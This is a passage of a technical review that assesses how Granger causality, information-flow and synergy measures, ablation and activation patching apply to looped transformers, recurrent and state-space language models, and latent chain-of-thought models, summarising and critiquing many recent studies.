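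The input x enters at every step. In each cycle, L runs for T steps while H stays fixed, and H then updates once from the result. Several cycles make up a segment, and the model can run many segments on one problem. Wang and colleagues found that the changes in L shrank during each cycle and jumped again after each H update, while H settled steadily. They call this pattern hierarchical convergence and credit it with preventing the network from settling too early. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

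Later experiments supported HRM's performance more than the explanation for it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured a score of 32 per cent on hidden puzzles. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size kept the score within about 5 percentage points of the original. Repeating the segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

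Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed H and gave L eight layers instead of four. On Sudoku, this version performed as well as or slightly better than the original, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Less is More* (2025) also drops the separate modules. It keeps the two states but updates both with a single network, and it reinterprets them as the current answer and the intermediate reasoning behind it.

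Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the states themselves. Averaged over many Sudokus, the error fell smoothly from one segment to the next, but on a single hard puzzle it usually stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. Some runs settled at a fixed point that was not a solution. On very easy puzzles, the model kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time, and it sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. Training on partly solved puzzles eliminated this instability.

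These jumps happen at different segments in different puzzles, so any regression that pools puzzles would show a gradual improvement that hardly any individual run shows. Grouping runs by the segment at which they jump would help, much as Asadpour and Wong-Lin aligned their trials to the decision.

A lagged measure could probably detect the two speeds, but it would mostly rediscover the schedule in the code. Suppose that H changes by c times the state of L at every T-th step and not at all in between, and that L is a fresh draw each time. One regression over all steps then gives

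F(L→H) = −ln( 1 − 1/T )

This is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for T = 2 and 0.11 for T = 10. The weight c cancels out, so the value depends only on how often H updates. Fitting only the update steps leaves no error, and F becomes infinite. The schedule works like the gate z, which also gave ln 2 when it was open half the time.

HRM's H module uses the L module's state from the same step, so a test limited to earlier steps would exclude the actual cause unless the analyst recorded each module's update as a separate time point. Even then, the series would be short. At ARC Prize's baseline settings (two cycles of two steps in each of 16 segments), L updates 64 times and H 32 times. HRM also starts from the same state every time, so runs differ only in the puzzle.

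A module that updates rarely is slow whatever it computes, so detecting two speeds would not establish that H plans. The replacement experiments show that a network can learn the task without H, but they do not prove that H is idle in the original model. Determining what H does there would require intervening on it in the trained two-module network.

### Two scales in a looped transformer

In the transformer that Pappone and colleagues studied, the two scales are distances rather than speeds. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with three separate loops, around layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over the first 5 to 10 passes. Successive steps also pointed in somewhat different directions, with a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training (1 would mean the same direction), so the path resembles a tightening spiral.

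Loops were compared with the transitions between them by dividing the length of the jump from one block to the next by the average step inside the preceding loop. This ratio was well above 1 at both transitions, but it depends partly on how long the loop runs. If steps start at length 1 and halve with every pass, a jump of length 2 gives a ratio of 4.3 after four passes and 16 after sixteen. A single ratio therefore exaggerates the contrast between small refinements and large jumps when loops are long. The contrast is still plausible, since the first steps of a loop can be compared directly with the jump.

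The ratio also measures how far a block moves the state, not how much the block influences the answer. A block can shift every input's state by the same large amount, which produces a high ratio but no variation across inputs for a Granger test to detect. A small shift could still determine the answer.

This model has one advantage for lagged prediction. Pappone and colleagues add random noise when they apply a looped block, which could supply the independent variation that HRM lacks, at least during the early passes. However, the model has no feedback between scales to discover. Each loop finishes before the next begins, so layer 7 cannot influence layer 4 while the model processes a given text, and the direction of every link between loops is known without recording any states.

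## Measurements of activity in trained deep networks

The code of a trained network shows which way signals can travel, so recording its activity is most useful for finding which units matter to a task. Researchers can check the result by removing those units and running the network again. The two methods gave similar results in some networks with three hidden units (units between input and output), but contradictory results in one language model.

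### Information about a message

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested this approach on small static classifiers. They measured information about a chosen message M, such as the correct label of an example. The varied inputs in a dataset give the measure the variation it needs. The flow of information about M at a unit V is

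F_M(V) = max over S of I( M ; X(V) | X(S) )

X(V) is the activity of V, and S is any set of other units in the same layer. I is the number of bits of information that V adds about M once the activities in S are known.

The maximum over S lets the measure detect synergy. If one unit holds a random bit R and another is 1 when M and R differ and 0 otherwise, each has a flow of one bit, although neither alone carries information about M. Exact copies also keep their flow, because S can exclude the other copy, whereas conditional Granger causality gives them a value of zero.

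A connection of weight w leaving V has a flow of |w|·F_M(V). To test this measure, Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks on each dataset and removed connections one at a time. They measured flow about two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. Removing connections with flow about the label should lower accuracy, and removing those with flow about the attribute should lower bias, meaning how well one can guess the attribute from the output. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the drop in accuracy or bias after its removal.

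| Data and network | Label, first layer | Label, last layer | Attribute, first layer | Attribute, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 3 hidden units | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census incomes, 3 hidden units | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census incomes, 6 hidden units | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 30 hidden units | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Flow explained at most 59 per cent of the variance in the effect of removing a connection (0.77 squared). It predicted little in the last layers, probably because the two output units encode the same answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. In the digit network, no layer exceeded 0.19. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection rarely matters in a network of that size.

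Part of the success may come from the weights, since all connections leaving one unit have the same F_M(V) and only their weights distinguish them. The reported correlations do not show how well weight alone would have predicted the effects.

Flow was more useful for choosing groups of connections or units to weaken. When the researchers gradually weakened those with the most flow about the attribute relative to the label, bias on the artificial data fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 2. In a check on the census data, weakening randomly chosen ones gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy. The digit network behaved similarly to the smaller networks, even though flow barely predicted the effect of its individual connections.

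A unit can also have a large flow and no effect, or an effect and no flow, and Venkatesh and colleagues construct an example of each. A unit may respond strongly to the protected attribute, and so have a large flow, while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. Multiplying by |w| solves this problem for the unit's own connections, but a signal can also reach the next unit and go no further.

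The opposite example is a unit with no flow that controls a signal passing through another unit. Let M be a random bit, and let W be independent of M, equal to 0 half the time and −2 otherwise. The network's output is a ReLU that receives both:

output = max(0, M + W)

The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2, so it contains 0.31 bits of information about M. Removing the unit that holds W fixes W at 0 and raises this to 1 bit. However, W has no flow about M for any choice of S. This result comes from choosing M as the message, since W helps to predict the output but contains no information about M.

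### Relays in recurrent networks

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, looked for the nodes that carry information through a recurrent network. They compared plain recurrent networks with two designs, the LSTM and the GRU, whose learned gates control when the state stores or erases information. Each network had 12 recurrent nodes. One task was to remember whether each of three sensors had been above or below average, and the other was to track a moving block and later report its size, direction and brightness. They trained 20 networks for each combination of design, task and delay, all to at least 98 per cent accuracy.

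They divided the nodes into a relay set and the rest, and defined the relayed information as

I_R = I( input ; output ; relay nodes | remaining nodes )

This is the information that input, output and relay nodes share and the remaining nodes lack. Twelve nodes can be divided into relay and remaining nodes in 4,096 ways, so Hintze and colleagues started with every node in the relay set and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lost the least information, which takes only 77 evaluations. If two nodes hold the same bit, removing either one loses the whole bit, so the procedure attributes the entire loss to the node removed first and none to the other.

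The knockout test set groups of nodes to zero just after the network had received all its information. Knocking out the nodes that relayed one item, such as the block's size, reduced accuracy on that item more than on the other two. Knocking out nodes that the method had not picked had little effect, while knocking out large groups reduced accuracy on all three items. The pattern held for all three designs and both tasks.

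The knockouts were necessary because I_R cannot distinguish information a network uses from information it merely holds. In a network that is almost always right, the item in the input and the answer in the output are nearly identical, so requiring the relay nodes to share information with both adds little to requiring that they share it with one.

Hintze and colleagues also tracked where the information was at each step. In the LSTM and GRU, it settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same nodes. In plain networks trained for one fixed delay, it kept moving from node to node. Plain networks trained with delays that varied from 1 to 5 steps kept it in place, much as the LSTM and GRU did.

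A node that holds a bit steadily is predictable from its own past and therefore has no Granger cause. During the delay, a Granger test would probably find more links in a plain network whose information drifts across nodes than in an LSTM that stores the same bit in one place. The test could find no links involving the LSTM's storage nodes even if they are essential to the task.

### Attention heads as time series

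The closest work to a Granger analysis at the scale of language models is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining life under water. Each model generated 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head. In the DeepSeek model, they recorded experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel branches that each process only some of the tokens.

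For every pair of heads, they measured how much the present values reveal about the next ones:

I( X₁(t), X₂(t) ; X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1) )

The method splits this quantity into 16 parts because the information can take four forms at each of the two steps: redundant, present only in head 1, present only in head 2, or synergistic. The researchers kept only two parts, the information that is synergistic at both steps and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

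Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The DeepSeek experts showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, which has published training checkpoints, the pattern was missing at the start of training and developed gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then ablated heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output probabilities more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage. They also used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of a small mathematics model, with five runs per condition. Training the synergistic half gave scores about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half. They found no such difference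 when training on worked solutions.

Synergy and depth are confounded in these experiments, because the synergistic heads lie mostly in the middle layers, whereas a random selection includes heads from every layer. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated how much each head in TinyLlama contributes on average in combination with others, and also found the most important heads in the middle layers (8 to 16 of 22). Middle heads could therefore matter for reasons unrelated to their synergy rank. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would test this.

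### What the synergy measure leaves out

The values for a pair of heads are symmetric, so they give no direction. They also exclude everything that transfer entropy measures, because the two parts that the researchers kept are both among the 12 that transfer entropy leaves out. Transfer entropy towards one head leaves out information that is synergistic at the next step, because that information is not available from either head alone. It also leaves out information that is redundant at both steps, because that information is already available from the receiving head's own past.

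The measure does not condition on other heads either, so a third head that drives both members of a pair can produce the whole result. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the measure captures only synergy between two heads. If a next state depends on three heads in a way that can't be detected from any two of them, the measure misses that dependence.

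The length of an output vector is also a very coarse summary, because two outputs of equal length can point in different directions and affect later layers quite differently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. Comparing one token with the next also misses the most direct influences between heads, because a head in layer 5 influences a head in layer 6 while the model is still processing the same token.

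The definition of redundancy may cause a more basic problem. Riedl and Rosas (Rosas also worked on the attention-head study) report that the study used the minimum rule, which for two sources and a target Y is

redundancy = min( I(X₁ ; Y), I(X₂ ; Y) )

Suppose two unrelated heads each hold a random bit and repeat it at the next step. Each head provides one bit of information about the pair's next state, so the rule gives one bit of redundancy. Together they provide two bits, which leaves one bit of synergy even though the heads are unrelated. Applying the rule to all 16 parts gives two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, and the other 14 parts sum to zero.

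A head could therefore rank as synergistic just because its activity is steady and unlike that of other heads. That would also fit the ablation results, since no other head could replace its signal. This possibility follows from the definitions, but only a test on the recorded data could show how much of the middle-layer pattern it explains. One test would pair heads recorded on different prompts, because those heads cannot interact.

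### Heads that predict one another

Unlike the synergy measure, a conditional Granger test would show direction and condition on other variables, but it would have to handle a lot of redundancy. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the state at each position. It attends to earlier positions based on how their keys compare with the current position's query, then copies information from their values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a head's vectors can be predicted from those of other heads at the same token.

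On ordinary web text, a linear combination of five other heads explained on average 76 per cent of the variance in a head's keys, and three heads explained 71 per cent. The best predictors were usually in the same layer. Before training, a single other head explained less than 5 per cent on average, so the redundancy comes from learning, not from the architecture.

The earlier formula for linear units, F = ln( 1 + c²·v / s² ), gives a rough estimate of how much F falls in a conditional test when other heads predict the source. Here v is the part of the source's variance that the other heads cannot explain. For a connection where c²/s² is 1 and the source has variance 1, F is ln 2, or 0.69, if the source is independent of the other heads. If they explain 76 per cent of its variance, v falls to 0.24 and F to 0.22. Prediction at the same token matters because the test compares the source's past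 value with the other heads' values at that same moment. The reduction in F would probably be greater in a full analysis, since the test conditions on all of a model's heads and there may be a thousand. However, the 76 per cent applies to keys, and head outputs may be less predictable.

Much of an attention head's signal can be reconstructed from other heads, but the remainder can still affect the model's answers. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* describes an intervention that halves the memory a model needs during generation by storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the others from them. Average accuracy on five tests fell by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. Reconstructing values did more harm than reconstructing keys.

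Redundancy also complicates ablation, because the remaining heads may compensate for the one removed. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports that the same head may help or interfere with a task depending on which other heads are active. Removing heads one at a time is therefore an incomplete standard for judging a Granger graph, and at least some ablations should remove several heads together.

### Correlated activity, wiring and groups of heads

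Measurements of activity can also be compared with the weights. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated from the weights alone how strongly each earlier head's output lines up with what each later head reads. They then correlated the heads' activity over tens of thousands of tokens, measuring each head's activity by the length of its output vector, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did. Across all pairs of heads in different layers, the correlation between the weight-based and activity-based values was only 0.075 in Llama-3.1 8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M.

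The correlations behind these averages varied with depth. In Pythia the correlation was 0.40 in the first third of the layers and slightly negative in the last third, whereas in GPT-2 it reached 0.20 in the middle and late layers. The activity measure could still be right where the match is weak, because the weights show only what a connection could transmit, and the model may not use that connection on a given text.

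Shared input had a clearer effect. The activity of heads in the same layer was strongly correlated, although these heads cannot influence one another. Li and colleagues reduced these correlations by removing the part of each head's activity that followed the overall size of the residual stream, but did not eliminate them. In Llama, heads in a layer that share key and value weights had an average correlation strength of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for other heads in the layer.

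The correlations worked better for finding heads with similar functions. Other researchers had used activation patching to map 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that help it identify who receives something in a sentence, and sorted them into seven roles. Li and colleagues grouped heads by their activity on unrelated text and compared the groups with these roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was about 0.4, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the roles and 0.05 in a network with random weights. Li and colleagues did not intervene on the groups.

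In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads that tend to be active together, then ablated each cluster and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of matching heads. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, ablating the clusters did more damage. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token to a few of many experts, the clustering was 3.05 standard deviations above chance, but ablating the cluster improved the model's predictions.

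OLMoE counts as an adaptive network, but one such model is not enough to attribute the failure to adaptivity. The result shows, however, that a statistically solid pattern in recorded activity can point to the wrong heads. For example, heads may be active together because the model routes similar tokens to the same experts, rather than because the heads work together.

### Direct Granger tests of deep models

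Searches of preprint archives and the wider web in early December 2026 found no Granger or transfer-entropy analysis of a looped or adaptive deep model, though they may have missed work that uses other names for these methods. For adaptive models, the closest work is the synergy study, which analyzed DeepSeek experts but measured neither Granger causality nor transfer entropy.

*C07 — Granger Causality*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, a website that collects methods for testing explanations of neural networks, describes a method for ordinary transformers that treats layers as time steps. Head i Granger-causes head j if the activation of i in one layer improves the prediction of j in a later layer, beyond what the activation of j one layer before that provides. According to the page, common input from the residual stream can confound the result. The page reports no experiments.

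The recipe also treats head 3 in layer 5 as the past of head 3 in layer 6, although they are separate components with separate weights and their shared number is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model unchanged but changes the past that the test uses for each head. A looped model does not have this problem, because the same head runs again at every pass.

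Its companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, conditions on all other components that could influence the target, then keeps only the links that recur across many random subsamples of the data. This protects against chance findings, but a false link from a common driver will recur as reliably as a real one. The page therefore recommends using the links as candidates for intervention and treats a strong link without an interventional effect as a sign of confounding. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* interprets the same pattern as redundancy, with other components compensating for the damaged one. Ablating the suspected substitutes as a group could distinguish the two explanations, since this should have an effect if the components are redundant but not if the link is merely confounded.

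*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) is closer to a lagged regression inside a language model. It describes a linear model in which each concept depends on concepts at earlier tokens and on other concepts at the same token. The same-token terms can represent influences between layers that a purely lagged test misses. However, the concepts are inferred from the activity, so a link between two of them does not identify a connection between particular units.

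Suitable recordings are easy to make, but they become too short as the number of recorded values grows. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recordings of 128 values over 256 generated tokens, taken from four layers of a model with 1,024 values per layer. A regression with two lags would have 256 predictors for only 254 usable time points, so it could fit any unit perfectly. The analysis would need to pool many texts, and it would still omit over 99 per cent of the model's state.

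In *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, Simeon (2026) combined sessions that each recorded different neurons in a small recurrent network, then used a Granger-based step to refine the estimated weights. A linear approximation recovered the simulated weights better than an estimator given the true nonlinearity. Stimulating the network made its connections easier to identify but disturbed its normal activity, so the best amount of stimulation depended on how many neurons each session recorded. The networks were artificial, modelled on small brain circuits, and the result may not extend to dense layers.

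Bai applies Granger's definition of causality to a prompt and the next word, but does not test internal units. Under this definition, the prompt causes the next word whenever it affects that word's probability. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) and *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) use trained networks to find causal links in outside data.

Studies of looped models have mostly used other methods. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists probing studies, which test what information a state contains, and analyses of fixed points. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* uses derivatives and eleven families of causal experiments, and *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines learned stopping gates.

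The loops' behaviour would also make a lagged test difficult. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), many looped models settle into a constant cycle in which each layer of the block returns to the same state on every pass. Recording once per pass then gives constant values. The values do change if they are recorded after every layer, but all units share one rhythm, which is the condition that Kispersky and colleagues blamed for the false link in the crab.

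## Interventions on latent steps and looped models

When an experimenter overwrites a state in a static network, the change passes through each remaining layer once on its way to the output. In a network that feeds its states back, the changed state returns as input to the same weights, which may amplify the change, pass it on or erase it. If the answer stays the same, the state may have been unimportant, or later computation may have undone the change.

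### Recurrent and state-space language models

State-space language models such as Mamba replace attention with a recurrent state that each new word updates. In simplified form, one layer computes

s(t) = A(t)·s(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

y(t) = C(t)·s(t) + D(t)·x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input at position t, s(t) its recurrent state and y(t) its output. In Mamba, the coefficients themselves depend on the input. Unlike a transformer layer, this layer has a direct link from each position to the next, so text positions are a true time axis.

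In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods designed for transformers on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. The methods were steering a model by adding a vector to its internal states, reading its predictions from intermediate layers, and extracting correct answers from models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of these worked, and some worked better when they used the compressed recurrent state.

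Activation patching also worked on Mamba, but the results differed from those for transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to facts such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. In transformers, the feedforward part of each layer matters at an early site, where one would expect the model to recall the fact, but not at a late one. Mamba's state-space outputs matter only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models, and no component specialises in the early site. Patching therefore did not identify which part of Mamba recalls the fact.

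*Towards Universality* (2024) had to modify path patching: it patched the recurrent state of one layer and let the change spread by every route except the recurrent states of other layers. On the task of continuing a repeated pattern, layer 17 had the largest effect, layer 20 had a weaker one, and most other layers had almost none.

Mamba also has no explicit attention heads to patch or remove. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, scaled groups of activations instead. Multiplying selected groups by 2 or 5 improved performance by 8.27 per cent on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. But the procedure selected 668 of the 768 groups in a small Mamba model, so it does little to show where in the model a function is carried out.

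These studies mostly examine which layer or component matters, not how a change moves through successive updates of the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the second question as one that transformer research has not addressed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, come closest to answering it. They use the Jacobian lens, which takes the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one and averages it over many prompts. This gives each word a direction in the earlier state, which an experimenter can use to read or edit a concept.

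For Mamba, Wang and Reid computed one lens that follows only the layer's current output and another that also follows its later recurrent states. In Mamba-2, the second lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than a lens on the residual stream in all six families of tasks. On order-of-operations problems, it scored 0.795 out of 1, compared with 0.460 for the residual-stream lens. The recurrent state therefore reveals some information more clearly than the residual stream does. However, the effects of editing the two are not simply additive. In Mamba-3, editing both at once could undo a redirection that editing the recurrent state alone had achieved.

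### Setting latent steps to zero

Latent reasoning steps suit interventions well because each is a single state with a clear place in a sequence. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B, always with six latent steps. CODI trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

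In each test, they set one latent state to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and compared the final answer with that of a normal run. The flip rate of step t is the share of questions whose answer changed:

Flip(t) = (questions with a different answer) / (all questions)

Several models had flip rates of about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Rates mostly stayed below 0.1 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The rates varied by step and in several cases peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut generally had higher rates than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models had lower rates.

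Li and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies more on latent computation than everyday knowledge does. The answer format may also contribute, because a small disturbance can more easily change one digit of a number than switch a model's choice among five options. Flips also include wrong answers that become right, so a flip rate of 0.2 does not mean that accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

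A low flip rate also does not mean that a step is idle. Li and colleagues changed only one step at a time, so a step could have a low rate because another step also holds its result.

Zero is also an unusual value for a hidden state, so the model may fail because the input is strange rather than because it has lost the information in that step. To check this, Li and colleagues tried five alternatives on CODI with Llama3-1B. They replaced the state with its average over all steps or its average at that step, or added noise to the original state or to either average. Weaker disturbances flipped fewer answers, but the pattern across steps stayed similar. For that model, the relative importance of the steps is therefore better supported than the exact share of answers flipped. Replacing a state with its average at the same step is the most targeted test, because it removes only what is specific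 to one question and keeps what all questions have in common.

Li and colleagues also made the models answer after each latent step and counted a question as solved from its first correct answer onward. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved questions levelled off after a few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. But this share can never fall, even if the model later answers incorrectly. Independent random guesses among five options would bring it to 74 per cent after six steps, so some of the increase may be luck.

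### From one latent step to another

Flip rates do not reveal the route by which a step affects the answer. Li and colleagues therefore zeroed step t and decoded the answer at a later step s. If the correct answer consists of L tokens a₁ to a_L, the influence of t on s is

W(t,s) = average over questions of (1/L) · Σₗ KL( pₛ(· | a₁…aₗ₋₁) ‖ p̃ₛ(· | a₁…aₗ₋₁) )

Here pₛ is the model's probability distribution for the next answer token in a normal run, and p̃ₛ is the corresponding distribution after the intervention. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Both runs receive the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so chance differences in wording cannot affect the comparison.

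Six steps give 15 values of W, one for each pair of an earlier and a later step. Li and colleagues calculated the same values for models trained to write out their reasoning, after dividing each text into at most six steps. They measured what share of the total influence ran between neighbouring steps. If all 15 values were equal, this share would be 0.33. On GSM8K, it was at least 0.6 for every model that wrote out its reasoning, so influence in those models ran mostly from each step to the next.

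The latent models had much lower shares, and more of their influence arrived at the last two steps. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early step often led directly to the sixth step. CODI had fewer such links and varied more between base models. The published graphs exaggerate the contrast because they draw only each step's strongest outgoing link, while the shares use all 15 values.

Li and colleagues call the long links skip connections. The architecture allows such connections, since attention lets a later step read an earlier one directly. But a large W(1,6) alone does not establish that the influence bypassed the steps in between, because W measures the total effect on the decoded answer. Zeroing step 1 might change steps 2 to 5 in ways that alter the answer only at step 6. A version of path patching could test for a direct effect by zeroing step 1, restoring steps 2 to 5 to their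 normal values and checking whether the answer at step 6 still changes.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. The intervention removes all of a latent step, which is a single state, but Li and colleagues changed only the state at the last token of a written step. Information from the other tokens was still available to later steps, which may have weakened the long-range links measured in the written reasoning.

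The choice of readout also matters. Li and colleagues selected yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways across repeated samples, then measured support for the less likely answer at each latent step. When they scored the two answers in the usual answer format, this support was low from early on. A separate probe of the same states showed considerably more support, which dropped only at the last step. Since W relies on the usual answer format, it could miss influences on an alternative answer that the state still contains.

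All of these results come from using exactly six steps. A different number might divide the computation among the steps differently, and models that choose their own number of steps are a separate case.

### Latent steps with known contents

On ordinary questions, nobody knows what each latent step should contain. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided this problem by training a three-layer CODI model on arithmetic with known intermediate results. In the simplest version, the model receives three numbers and computes

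s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1

s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. The answer is s₃. The intermediate result s₂ was readable at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and restored one state at a time from the correct run. Restoring the marker that opens the latent steps brought accuracy back to 100 per cent. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80 per cent and restoring the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring a later step did not recover any accuracy, even though s₂ was readable there.

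A second experiment showed that the third and fourth latent steps contain a usable copy of s₂, although the first result alone might suggest that the model ignores the later steps. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any latent step or marker, accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Letting it attend to any one of the first four latent steps again recovered most of the accuracy.

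The likely explanation is that repairing an early step also repairs the steps computed from it, whereas repairing a late step leaves the wrong value in all the earlier ones, so the answer position reads one correct copy and several wrong ones. Both experiments are sound and test whether one copy is enough, but in one the other copies are absent and in the other they conflict with it.

The last input, x₃, takes a different route, passing almost directly to the answer. When Liang and Pan changed x₃, restoring latent steps never helped, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered 100 per cent. In calculations with four or more operations, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, so six latent steps do not necessarily carry out six steps of a calculation.

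### Looped models that settle into a cycle

In a looped model, the state may also stop changing from one pass to the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* proves that if a whole block has a fixed point, each layer inside it has one too. Suppose a block with layers B₁ to Bₖ returns a state X unchanged. The first layer outputs B₁(X), and the remaining layers turn this back into X, so B₁ outputs B₁(X) again on the next pass. The same argument applies to every layer. The fixed points can differ from layer to layer, so the state follows a closed cycle.

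The study ran four looped models on 256 arithmetic problems and measured how far each state was from its value after 128 passes. Huginn, a smaller model called Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping after its original training all approached that value quickly. Ouro kept drifting, although its attention patterns looked much the same on each of the first eight passes. Ouro was trained with only four passes, so 128 is far outside its normal range.

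Once the states converge, attention must converge too, because the change in a layer's attention pattern between passes is at most a constant times the change in its input. Each layer's role therefore becomes constant across passes. In the converted Llama model, the looped block repeats the middle stages of the original model's processing on every pass, while the layers before and after it perform the first and last stages.

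Input injection contributes a lot to this stability. In untrained 12-layer models, no design converged without it. Most did with it, although the arrangement of normalisation layers used in Ouro remained unstable. For looped models that do not normalise the residual stream, one can write the update as

h(r+1) = A·h(r) + B·e + (nonlinear part)

where e is the injected input. If one ignores the nonlinear part, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the slowest-fading part of a difference shrinks or grows per pass in the long run. Without injection, A leaves the state as it is and the radius is exactly 1. In the converted Llama model, the radius is 0.48.

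If the distance to the fixed point shrank by exactly this factor on every pass, 2.5 per cent of it would remain after five passes and less than 0.1 per cent after ten. The variation between passes, which a lagged test needs, would shrink at the same rate.

The same equation predicts that adding a vector d to the state changes the state n passes later by Aⁿ·d, so the change shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the fixed point. If a model's starting state has no lasting effect, an edit to the state should have none either, unless the experimenter repeats the edit or changes e instead. This prediction leaves out the nonlinear part, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

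### Edits that later passes undo

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, an earlier study by Wang and Reid, provides such a check for Huginn and a contrasting case in Ouro. In one experiment, they swapped one concept inside the model for another, such as one country for another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. In Ouro, they ran 192 trials for each choice of passes.

| Passes edited | Answers that followed the edit |
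|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second, third and fourth | 38% |

A static model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 42 per cent, so editing all the remaining passes makes Ouro about as easy to redirect as an ordinary transformer. The differences between single passes are less certain, since the confidence interval for editing only the third runs from 23 to 36 per cent.

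Edits in the second and fourth passes failed for different reasons. Wang and Reid ranked all possible next words by probability after each pass. In failed trials with an edit in the second pass, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass but fell to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place, so later passes had undone the edit. With an edit in the fourth pass, no later pass could undo it, but the original answer was already in first place and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11. A single score for the concept's importance would not distinguish an edit that was later undone from one that came too late to change the answer.

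The repair also has limits. Removing the direction of one concept in the second pass left all 42 previously correct answers intact, but removing ten directions that together describe much more of the state left only 6 intact. Removing ten directions for random words left between 87 and 97 per cent of answers intact, so the number of directions removed does not alone explain the damage. A narrow ablation in a single pass can therefore make an important state look irrelevant.

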